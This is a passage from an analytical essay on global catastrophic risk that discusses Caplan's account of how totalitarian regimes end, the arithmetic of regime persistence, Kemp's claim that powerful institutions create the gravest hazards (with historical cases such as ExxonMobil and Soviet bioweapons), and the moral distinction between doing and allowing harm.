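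Exit and imitation are further checks. Caplan pointed out that governments have to treat people reasonably well if they want to keep workers and capital, and that different policies side by side make it easier to tell which one works. Airline fares illustrate the second point. Airlines that flew only within Texas or within California were outside the Civil Aeronautics Board's control and charged much less on comparable routes. Reformers used those fares as evidence, and Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Without that evidence, the Board's defenders could have argued that its higher fares reflected the cost of flying.

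Elections and newspapers correct visible harm better than they correct neglect. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness, so in a working democracy a harmful act is more likely to meet resistance than a harmful omission. This weakens the case for fearing democratic governments more for what they do than for what they fail to do, but it doesn't apply where elections and the press no longer constrain the government.

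### Why past totalitarian states ended or softened

Caplan asked what would happen if every check failed at once. By his count, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. He wanted to know whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived, in which case they hardly count as a global catastrophic risk, or whether these ended by luck and a later one might last indefinitely.

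Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime after twelve years. Hitler had faced no serious internal opposition as dictator, and his generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan saw every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their successors softened the regimes. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, but his break with Stalin demoralised the party. By 1985 reliable veterans of Stalin's time were hard to find, so the leadership chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 and in effect returned farming to private hands. China remained a dictatorship, though in Caplan's view no longer a totalitarian one.

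Caplan concluded that these systems changed course because new leaders had become unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They changed their minds mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials saw the most of the outside world, so they were especially likely to lose faith. Caplan rejected the common Western view that the systems changed because they did not work, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

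Contact with free countries corrupts a totalitarian ruler's possible successors. A regime can try to isolate itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then has trouble borrowing ideas and may fall so far behind that foreign states can overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

Caplan probably gives too little weight to economic failure, because a Soviet leadership with a thriving economy would have had less reason to pick a reformer. He admitted that the evidence is thin, since the falls of the communist governments of eastern Europe were so closely connected that they amount to about one case. North Korea fits his account badly, because the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, next door to a far richer South Korea. A totalitarian state can therefore survive both succession and comparison with a richer neighbour, and may be able to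 last longer among free neighbours than Caplan supposed.

### What a world state would lack

If one totalitarian state ruled the whole world, its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. The main danger to such an order would be secession, because one of the new countries might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

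Technology might remove other checks. Caplan thought the threat to totalitarian regimes came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans might find them, psychiatric drugs might make people docile, and genetic testing might exclude those inclined to think critically. He did not expect better surveillance to prolong totalitarian rule much, because the old regimes had kept their populations in fear without it. He acknowledged that fax machines and photocopiers had helped to undermine communism, and that a docile population would suffer less violence.

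The last technology on Caplan's list is life extension, since a ruler who never dies needs no successor. He thought it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. The economist Robin Hanson, discussing a similar argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, objected that a long life does not guarantee stable values. Cities and nations outlive any person, yet their values change, and people change theirs within a lifetime.

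An ageless ruler could also lose power by other means. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, however long the emperor had already ruled, and that half were over within ten years. Many of those emperors died of illness or old age. If only a tenth of the endings had other causes, such as coups, half of all ageless emperors would lose the throne within 100 years, and the chance that any one of them would rule for 1,000 years would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent.

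### The singleton and the idea of lock-in

A world state could be a democracy or a tyranny. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. The inhabitants could pursue different goals and elect their government, as people in liberal democracies do now. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity or its descendants will eventually form one.

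He also described the main drawback, which is that a bad world government would remove the remedies available when a single country is badly governed. People can emigrate from such a country, its neighbours can intervene or overtake it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it as a safeguard, though a central government that later turned bad could presumably abolish them.

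Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's division into states does. Caplan replied that a world government would have to begin democratically anyway. He worried that it might later decay into totalitarianism, when no free country remained outside it.

Such a decay would destroy humanity's long-term potential only if it led to lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that defining lock-in as the impossibility of change misses a central case, in which rulers could change course but never will. Their subjects would be little better off than if change were impossible. He preferred a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out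 in the long run falls sharply. On that definition, lock-in comes in degrees, and people can lock in good things as well as bad ones.

MacAskill argued that political orders could stop changing even though they always have changed, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have so far died, failed to control what the next generation believed, and faced foreign rivals, and he thought that new technology, including artificial intelligence, could remove each of these sources of change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a global government, whose constitution might last for an extremely long time with no competing states. The roulette analogy shows only that change can stop, and how likely a regime is to last depends on how often something would still bring it down.

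### The arithmetic of persistence

If a regime has the same probability p of ending in every year, its chance of surviving for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of ending | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100 years | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent | practically zero |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 years | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
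| 0.01 per cent | 10,000 years | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

Cutting a regime's yearly chance of ending from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes it more than 8,000 times as likely to last a millennium. An observer could not easily tell the two most stable regimes apart, since both would probably outlive the observer.

Uncertainty about the rate makes the regime more likely to persist than one might guess. Someone who thinks the three rates in the table are equally likely should give the regime a 42 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, the average of the three results. Averaging the rates first gives 0.37 per cent a year and a chance of only 2.5 per cent, which is wrong because it leaves out the possibility that the regime is very stable.

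The formula assumes that an old regime is no more likely to fall than a young one, and some evidence supports this. Samuel Arbesman examined 41 ancient empires and found that their lifetimes varied roughly as they would under a constant risk. The average was 220 years, according to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. This corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.45 per cent, at which roughly one empire in a hundred would last a millennium. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also reports a constant risk for agrarian civilisations.

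A larger dataset, covering 324 states across five millennia, suggests the opposite. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The levelling off allowed a few states to last much longer than usual, according to Washington State University's announcement of the study. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years.

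Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, proposed a mechanism for decline. They modelled an empire's territory x with the equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − e^(αt))

r is the rate of expansion, α is the growth rate of the administrative burden, and t is time measured from the empire's peak. Before the peak, the bracket is positive and the empire grows. Afterwards, the burden outweighs the gains and the empire shrinks. For the British Empire, their best fit put α at about 7 per cent a year. As a rough check, they estimated that Britain's Colonial Service grew by 5 to 7 per cent a year, from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

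The curve fits all fourteen empires they chose, but all fourteen had risen and fallen, and the equation always produces a fall when α is positive. They also removed some abrupt changes from the data before fitting the curve. A more basic problem is that they measured territory, which an empire can lose without its regime collapsing. Britain lost its empire but kept its system of government.

A regime's chance of lasting would depend heavily on how its risk of collapse changed with age. If a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent doubled every century, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would drop from 37 per cent to practically nothing. But a regime might also learn to protect itself. If a yearly risk of 1 per cent steadily halved every century, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise from 0.004 per cent to about 24 per cent, and the chance of lasting for ever would be almost as high. We can't tell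 from history which pattern a world state would follow, because every state in these datasets could break up, and most had neighbours who could conquer them.

### How likely is a lasting world tyranny?

Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also explained how this figure would change under certain conditions.

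| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5 per cent |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3 per cent |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10 per cent |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1 per cent |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25 per cent |

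The last two rows matter most. A totalitarian world government would almost certainly require the number of countries to fall to one, so the overall 5 per cent risk must be roughly 25 per cent of the chance that this happens. Caplan's estimates therefore imply a chance of about 20 per cent that the world will become a single country within a millennium. A reader who accepts the rest of his reasoning but thinks that chance is 2 per cent should put the risk at 0.5 per cent.

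In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a separate estimate for roughly the next century. It put the chance that technology will make permanent rule possible at 25 per cent, the chance that someone will then attempt it at 25 per cent, and the chance that the attempt will succeed at 5 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about 0.3 per cent. Caplan's figure, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5 per cent per century. The two estimates are close, but they measure somewhat different outcomes, and 80,000 Hours knew of Caplan's figure and cited it. The 80,000 Hours estimate would exceed 1 per cent if the chance of success were 20 per cent.

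No totalitarian state has lasted a century, as sceptics can point out, but hardly any has had the chance. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, Mao's China, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and North Korea are among the clearest cases, and only the Soviet Union, which lasted 74 years, began more than a century ago. Their combined record is more informative. The five have ruled for about 195 years in total, and four have ended, a rate of roughly 2 per cent a year. A regime with that rate would have practically no chance of lasting a millennium, and the rate would have to fall twentyfold to raise the chance to 37 per cent. That is a large fall, but foreign armies ended two of the four regimes, and Caplan attributes the other two endings to succession and comparison with freer countries. If he is right about the causes, a world state that had solved its succession problem would face none of these threats,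 because there would be no other countries to invade it or compare it with.

The better objection is that a world state is unlikely. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because empires broke up. Caplan himself thought world government improbable in the immediate future. He relied on the example of the European Union, which he judged to be about halfway to a regional government, but the United Kingdom has since left it. The failures of cooperation that worry people who fear inaction also weaken his case, since states that can't agree to share the cost of cutting emissions are unlikely to agree to merge. One government might still conquer the rest. Bostrom thought a state with a decisive technological lead could do so, while Caplan doubted that anyone could keep such a lead for long enough. 80,000 Hours adds that a tyranny might entrench itself in just one large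 country, which could still condemn a substantial fraction of humanity to live under it.

A great disaster could make a world state more likely. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Caplan feared that even the expectation of disaster might be enough, and he warned on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government for protection "could easily be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism". He accepted that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, but he thought that people had often exaggerated such dangers.

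He drew a wider lesson from the history of totalitarianism, that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century frequently grew rich, he wrote, while those that waged total war on it frequently starved. Mao's China fits the claim about total war well enough. The claim about doing nothing is much weaker, because South Korea and Taiwan, which were among the countries that escaped poverty most successfully that century, redistributed farmland and steered credit towards exporters.

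## The case that powerful institutions create the risks themselves

Most of the arguments so far are about how governments respond to danger. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and co-author of the survey of treaties and agencies described earlier, thinks this focus overlooks where the danger comes from. In his view, the states and companies that people expect to prevent a catastrophe are largely the ones that make it possible, and they profit from doing so. If so, the same institutions would be responsible for both the harm and the failure to prevent it. An oil company, for example, sells the fuel and also lobbies against a carbon tax, which helps explain why the government does nothing.

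### Who builds the gravest hazards

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) uses "Goliath" for a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others, by violence if necessary, to control energy and labour. Ancient Rome was one, and he thinks today's states and large companies form another that covers the whole world. He calls institutions that both contribute to catastrophe and profit from it "agents of doom". In a BBC article about them, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power" (quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk).

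His main evidence is how few actors are involved. In an interview for Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), he said that the United States and Russia hold 85 per cent of nuclear warheads and that ten emitters, counting the European Union as one, produce about 80 per cent of emissions. He also named only three companies at the forefront of AI. The warhead figure is the strongest evidence, because nobody else could start a nuclear war on the same scale. The emissions figure is weaker evidence, because by other counts the top ten produce about two-thirds, and more than half of humanity lives in those ten places. The AI count leaves out Chinese developers.

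*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations' disaster risk office, also traces global catastrophic risks to human choices, but to those of whole societies. Kemp rejects this framing because he thinks it excuses the main producers. On the podcast *The Great Simplification* (2025), the host, Nate Hagens, objected that oil companies are only the pushers and the rest of us are the users. Kemp replied that 3M and DuPont, which manufactured the long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS, knew in the 1970s that these might cause cancer. Customers can hardly share the blame for a risk they had never heard of, but this is a weaker answer for petrol, which people still buy although they now know the risks.

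Carne Ross (2026), a former British diplomat who now calls himself an anarchist, goes further. He argues that governments make the gravest problems worse because of "their very nature". In his view, they assume that states must compete, claim the sole right to use violence, and pretend to have answers they don't have. Ross thinks the problems can be solved, but he doubts that institutions whose leaders benefit from the status quo can make the necessary decisions. He would eventually replace states with confederations of self-governing communities. His essay lists things going badly in 2026 but doesn't look for dangers that governments have reduced, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. It is therefore much stronger evidence that governments are doing badly now than that their nature is the cause.

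### Why creating a danger can pay

The argument holds even if nobody wants a catastrophe. Suppose a new weapon earns its maker $1 billion but adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a war that would do $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the profit. The company's owners would still be behaving quite normally if they went ahead. If they would bear a millionth of the damage, their own expected loss is only $10,000, and their chance of dying in the war rises by at most one in 10,000, roughly an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads.

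The people who would bear the other $10 billion might object if they knew, which gives the owners a reason to keep quiet. Military secrecy makes this easier, and it is hard to challenge because some of it is justified, such as keeping warhead designs secret. But the rules that protect those designs can also hide an accident or a doubtful estimate of what the enemy is building.

Profits and budgets then help institutions buy influence over the rules, as in regulatory capture. Expertise can also give them influence, without any payment. In 1978, when President Carter wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, the directors of the two main American weapons laboratories told him that the stockpile would become unreliable without testing. Three other experts, including a former director of Los Alamos, wrote to him to disagree. The directors may well have been sincere, but they were also advising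 on whether their own laboratories should lose much of their work. A complete test ban treaty was not ready to sign until 1996.

Rivalry makes restraint risky even for leaders who would prefer it. A state that holds back may lose a war, and a company may lose its market, which is one reason some AI companies have called for limits that would also bind their competitors. Leaders can also use rivalry as an excuse, since almost any programme looks necessary if an enemy might have one too.

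### What ExxonMobil knew

In 2015, journalists found memos showing that the oil company Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet, with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) examined more than 100 reports that the company's scientists had produced between 1977 and 2014, found 12 documents containing projections, and compared these with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, according to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*.

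Exxon's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). In a conference summary, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) added that the scientists had correctly dismissed a coming ice age and reasonably estimated how much carbon people could emit before warming reached 2°C.

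Exxon's leaders told the public something different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. At 0.20°C per decade, it would have warmed by about 0.4°C in that time.

This is strong evidence that the company misled people, but weaker evidence that its deception caused governments to fail. Independent scientists' projections were about as good as the company's, so governments had the same information from elsewhere. The company could have contributed to the failure by spreading public doubt and lobbying, but the study doesn't measure the effect of either.

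### The nuclear arms race

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush into building a hydrogen bomb. At a meeting in January 1950, President Truman asked whether the Russians could build one. His advisers said yes, and he approved the project within minutes. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have carried on either way. Rivalry between the two countries seems enough to explain this episode.

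Institutional interests helped produce the Soviet missile threat that the US Air Force had wrongly reported in the late 1950s. The Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, while the Army and Navy, which would not operate the American missiles built in response, expected far fewer. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had persuaded American intelligence that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

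The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Kemp credits diplomacy that began in the 1980s with cutting stockpiles by around 80 per cent, but he argues that it did not address the causes of arms races. Ross reports that the main nuclear powers are expanding their arsenals again and that China is seeking parity with the United States and Russia, which he thinks implies tripling its missiles and warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

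Kemp counts at least a dozen times when the world came close to nuclear war, and he expects any arms race that lasts for centuries to end in one. Even a yearly risk of 1 per cent would make nuclear war more likely than not within a century. Past cuts to nuclear arsenals were still worth making, because a war fought with fewer warheads would probably kill fewer people.

### A secret programme behind a treaty

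The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. In 1972, governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union helped to draft and signed at once. At about the same time, Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of their own biological weapons programme. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox, although the Soviet government had given more than a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign to eradicate smallpox.

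*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the Soviet leadership that genetic engineering had military uses. Scientists stood to gain from the weapons programme because it brought money and protection to Soviet genetics, which official dogma had crippled for decades.

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the matter in 1994 by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. The Biological Weapons Convention had provided no inspectors to send in 1979. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

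Many of those involved believed the Americans had a secret programme too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found disused buildings. He added that officials in Moscow still wanted a report accusing the United States. Alibek had left for America by the time he wrote this, and specialists doubt some of his claims, but nobody has found an American weapons programme that would have justified the Soviet one. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop, though Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

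### When a few people define catastrophe

Kemp has the same worry about people who study these dangers. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp argue that a small and unusual group has decided what counts as an existential catastrophe. Its members work mostly in a few elite universities and in the San Francisco Bay Area, often with funding from billionaires. Many believe that the future could contain enormous numbers of happy people, technologically enhanced or even simulated, and that losing this future would be the worst thing that could happen.

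The definition of existential catastrophe affects which policies look acceptable. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, humanity suffers such a catastrophe if its technology permanently stops advancing, even if people then live peacefully for a billion years. Abandoning a dangerous technology can therefore look like a disaster, especially if it requires giving up progress in general. Estimates of the future population can also make every other concern look negligible. Cremer and Kemp cite a calculation in which Bostrom assumed a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save 10³² lives in expectation, so a measure that achieved this would seem worth taking even if it killed a billion people.

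Cremer and Kemp call the danger that a remedy will do harm "response risk", and they expect fear of extinction to be the best excuse for emergency powers. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war served to justify giving one person the authority to launch nuclear weapons and greatly expanding official secrecy. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. But governments might use these powers more where they are least able to cope, which would produce the same pattern.

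None of these measures came from scholars of existential risk. Presidents claimed sole authority over nuclear weapons without any theory about future generations, and a forecast of millions of deaths would have served their purpose just as well. The history therefore shows that governments exploit fear of catastrophe. It is reasonable to suspect that an unusual definition of catastrophe makes this worse, but no case yet shows it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that unpopular moral views can be correct. But when such views guide a policy that could harm millions of people, it matters a good deal that those people never had a say.

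### Rivalry or unchecked power?

An arms race can equally be explained by a lack of authority. Each state arms because no one above it can guarantee that the others won't, so the fault lies in inaction, the failure to build common institutions. Kemp replies that only Goliaths fall into such traps. He points out that people in laboratory games usually avoid ruining a shared resource once they can talk, and that small hunter-gatherer groups have lived for many thousands of years without arms races.

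This is less convincing than his account of who builds the weapons. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could exchange pledges, and none ruled over the rest, yet every group with an uncertain threshold failed. Rivalry also plays a large part in Kemp's own history. He says Germanic peoples on Rome's borders, who had once governed themselves through assemblies, adopted chains of command partly because Rome threatened them. If threats can turn an egalitarian society into a Goliath, rivalry helps create hierarchy as well as resulting from it.

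States have also banned weapons. Cremer and Kemp themselves cite the 1976 convention against using changes to the environment as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curtailed research. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites to make sure. Many of the missiles were new, so it is hard to argue that governments give up only what they don't much want. The treaty contradicts Ross's claim that governments are bound by their nature to make things worse.

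The two readings lead to different expectations, which makes it possible to test them.

| What to look at | If rivalry without a higher authority is the cause | If unchecked power inside institutions is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A rival verifiably stops | The programme shrinks | The programme finds a new justification |
| Estimates of the rival's strength | Errors bear no relation to who would gain | The highest estimates come from those who would gain |
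| Institutions that already have an authority above them | They create few grave hazards | They create hazards and weaken the authority |
| The public gains a real say while the rivalry continues | Little changes | Restraint becomes more likely |

The end of the Cold War supports the view that rivalry, rather than the institutions themselves, creates the risks. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and cut its stockpile from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 10,500 in 2000. The missile gap is evidence against that view, and so is ExxonMobil, which always had a government above it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to classify. It grew after the United States had ended its own, but without inspections Soviet leaders could go on believing, or pretending, that the American programme continued. Serious inspections would have removed that excuse and exposed the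 Soviet laboratories, so they would have been the right remedy whether the cause was rivalry or the institutions themselves.

The table's last row has the least evidence behind it. Kemp imagines asking a jury of farmers, cleaners and nurses whether to carry out the first nuclear test, after telling them of a tiny chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. He is sure they would refuse. But physicists had already calculated that such a fire was practically impossible, and the jury would have heard that the bomb might end the war with Japan. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bomb's use. In 1962, Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by nearly two to one.

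Other cases give Kemp more support. Sweden gave up its plans for a nuclear bomb in the 1960s after a long public argument, although cost and the hope of American protection also influenced the decision. In Britain, Prime Minister Clement Attlee made the decision to build a bomb in 1947 in a small committee that excluded the ministers most likely to object to the expense. Under Kemp's proposal, ordinary citizens would sit on such a committee and see the secret estimates, which no nuclear power has tried.

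## Whether failing to help differs from doing harm

Many value systems make no distinction between action and inaction, as *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* notes, but many others do. If those others are right, a government that kills 1,000 people has acted worse than one that lets 1,000 die, and no government may kill a few people merely to save a few more. Whether this distinction holds therefore affects what governments may do to prevent a catastrophe and how severely people should judge them afterwards.

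### The case for a difference

Suppose a driver is hurrying to the shore to save five people from drowning. A man with a broken leg is lying in the only road, and the driver can reach them in time only by running over him. Most people think the driver must stop, although five people will then die instead of one.

The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original version of this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she held that people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence or if they remove an obstacle to it. Foot thought that a right against interference is usually stronger than a right to help, so running over the man needs far more justification than leaving the swimmers.

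Quinn (1989) defended a similar view in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* and gave a reason why rights against interference should take priority. If others may injure a man whenever they stand to gain more than he would lose, he has no real say over what happens to his body, which in effect belongs to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some rights must take priority, not that rights against interference must. Fiona Woollard has tried to show why they must, arguing that our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if other people may neither damage them nor demand their use whenever they are in need.

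### The case against it

James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels saw no moral difference between what the two men did. He concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that most killings are worse for other reasons, such as the killer's motives.

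Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is when it has none. The police may enter a home for reasons that would not excuse an ordinary citizen, yet an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an ordinary break-in. Neither Smith nor Jones had any justification, so their equal guilt doesn't show whether doing harm needs more justification than failing to help.

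Jonathan Bennett thought the difference between killing and letting die was how many of a person's options would avoid the death. Almost anything a driver might do would leave a man in the road alive, whereas very few things a passer-by might do would save a drowning stranger. Killing is therefore usually easier to avoid than letting die, which may be why we condemn it more. If Bennett is right, a minister who could save thousands of people with a signature has little excuse for not signing.

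The psychologists Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, offered an argument that suits public policy better than the bathtub example does. Suppose an official must either kill five people or let ten die, and the victims will be drawn at random from the same population. If the population is 1,000, acting lowers everyone's risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so everyone has reason to want the official to act.

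That is convincing when people share the risk, but not for the man in the road, who would go from almost certain survival to certain death. Some defenders of the distinction have reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill pointed out that almost everything we do will indirectly cause some deaths in the distant future, so a strict rule against doing harm seems to require us to do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh answered that harm needs special justification only if the act, judged beforehand, raised somebody's risk. By her test, a vaccination programme that lowers every child's risk is easy to justify, even though it will kill a few children whom nobody could have identified in advance.

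### Can a state say that it merely let something happen?

In 1984 a father in Wisconsin beat his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had known about the abuse and had returned Joshua to his father. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the Constitution had not obliged the state to protect him from a private person.

Robert Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) takes nearly the opposite view of what officials owe people. Goodin argued that utilitarianism, which judges policies by their total consequences, suits public officials even if it is a poor guide to private life. In his view, their job includes making choices for the public good that would be wrong for anyone else. According to a review for the Independent Institute, he also argued that whatever excuses individuals from a duty may be a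 reason for the state to take it on. For example, a private person can say that nobody else was contributing, but a government can tax everybody and organise the work.

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that governments can't defend themselves by saying they did nothing, because they are always choosing between policies. On their view, if each execution deterred 18 murders, a state that abolished the death penalty would be as involved in those 18 deaths as in an execution. (In 2012 the National Research Council found that existing studies could not show whether executions deter murder.) Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, objected that this argument implies too much. One study attributed 12,545 road deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the repeal of federal speed limits. By Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning, the government killed those people, and it might have a duty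 to impose an absurdly low limit.

In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, the philosopher Adam Hosein accepts that states have special duties to protect their citizens but denies that this makes harming them and failing to help them equally bad. In an example he borrows from Michael Moore, a father poisons his son for the insurance money, and the mother, who has an antidote, withholds it because she has insured the boy too. Both had a duty to protect their son and both deserve a murder conviction, but the father still seems more blameworthy.

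Hosein adds that a duty to protect people is also a reason not to hurt them. A bodyguard who punches the client breaks the contract at least as badly as one who lets somebody else do it. Hosein infers that the state's special duties don't change the balance between harming and failing to help, but that doesn't quite follow. If harming someone counts 5 against an act, failing to help counts 1, and a special duty adds 3 to each, the figures become 8 and 4, and the ratio falls from 5 to 2. His stronger argument is that people cannot promise what isn't theirs. A contract therefore can't entitle a bodyguard to break a bystander's leg, and likewise a state's duties to its own citizens don't entitle it to kill foreigners.

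Joshua DeShaney's case shows why governments need both a duty to protect people and a limit on harming them. The county was responsible for failing Joshua, and the fact that somebody else struck the blows does not excuse it. But it would not have been entitled to injure another child to save him. Lee similarly holds that governments owe people both protection and restraint, and that these duties can conflict.

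The distinction blurs when a government withdraws help it has been giving. Jeff McMahan proposed that people who remove a protection they provided themselves merely allow the resulting harm if the protection still needed their effort or had not yet begun to work. On this view, a rich country that stopped paying for its own vaccination programme abroad would be letting children die, while one that blocked another donor's programme would be doing harm. The first country might still have broken a promise that had led clinics not to make other plans.

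None of this can settle which failure is the greater danger. If neglect kills a hundred times as many people as misrule, neglect is the greater danger, even if each death from misrule is the worse wrong. Hosein allows that a large enough benefit can justify inflicting harm, so the distinction between doing harm and failing to help sets a higher standard for harmful policies but doesn't rule them all out.

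### Does the world order harm the poor?

Pamlin and Armstrong used extreme poverty as their example of a failure to act. The philosopher Thomas Pogge instead argues that the governments of rich countries, together with the elites of poor ones, impose rules that foreseeably keep people poor. Under two of these rules, other countries let whoever controls a territory borrow money in its people's name and sell its natural resources. A general who captures the capital can sell the oil, spend the proceeds on weapons and leave the debts to the next government, which makes a coup more tempting. If Pogge is right, the foreign buyers are more like people who buy stolen goods than people who refuse to give to charity.

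Pogge, in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, measures harm against a just world order. He requires only that its rules fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. He estimates that the poor would need about 1 per cent more of the world's income to secure basic necessities, which would leave the rich with 79 per cent instead of 80.

Risse, in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, replies that the same order has brought about an astonishing improvement. Most people were extremely poor in 1820, but only about a fifth were when he wrote. He judges the order against the past because he rejects two other comparisons. Nobody can know how Africa or Asia would have fared if Europeans had never conquered them. Comparing today's world with an imaginary state of nature in which resources are divided fairly might show that something is wrong, but not who is to blame.

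Some invented figures show how both men could accept the same facts.

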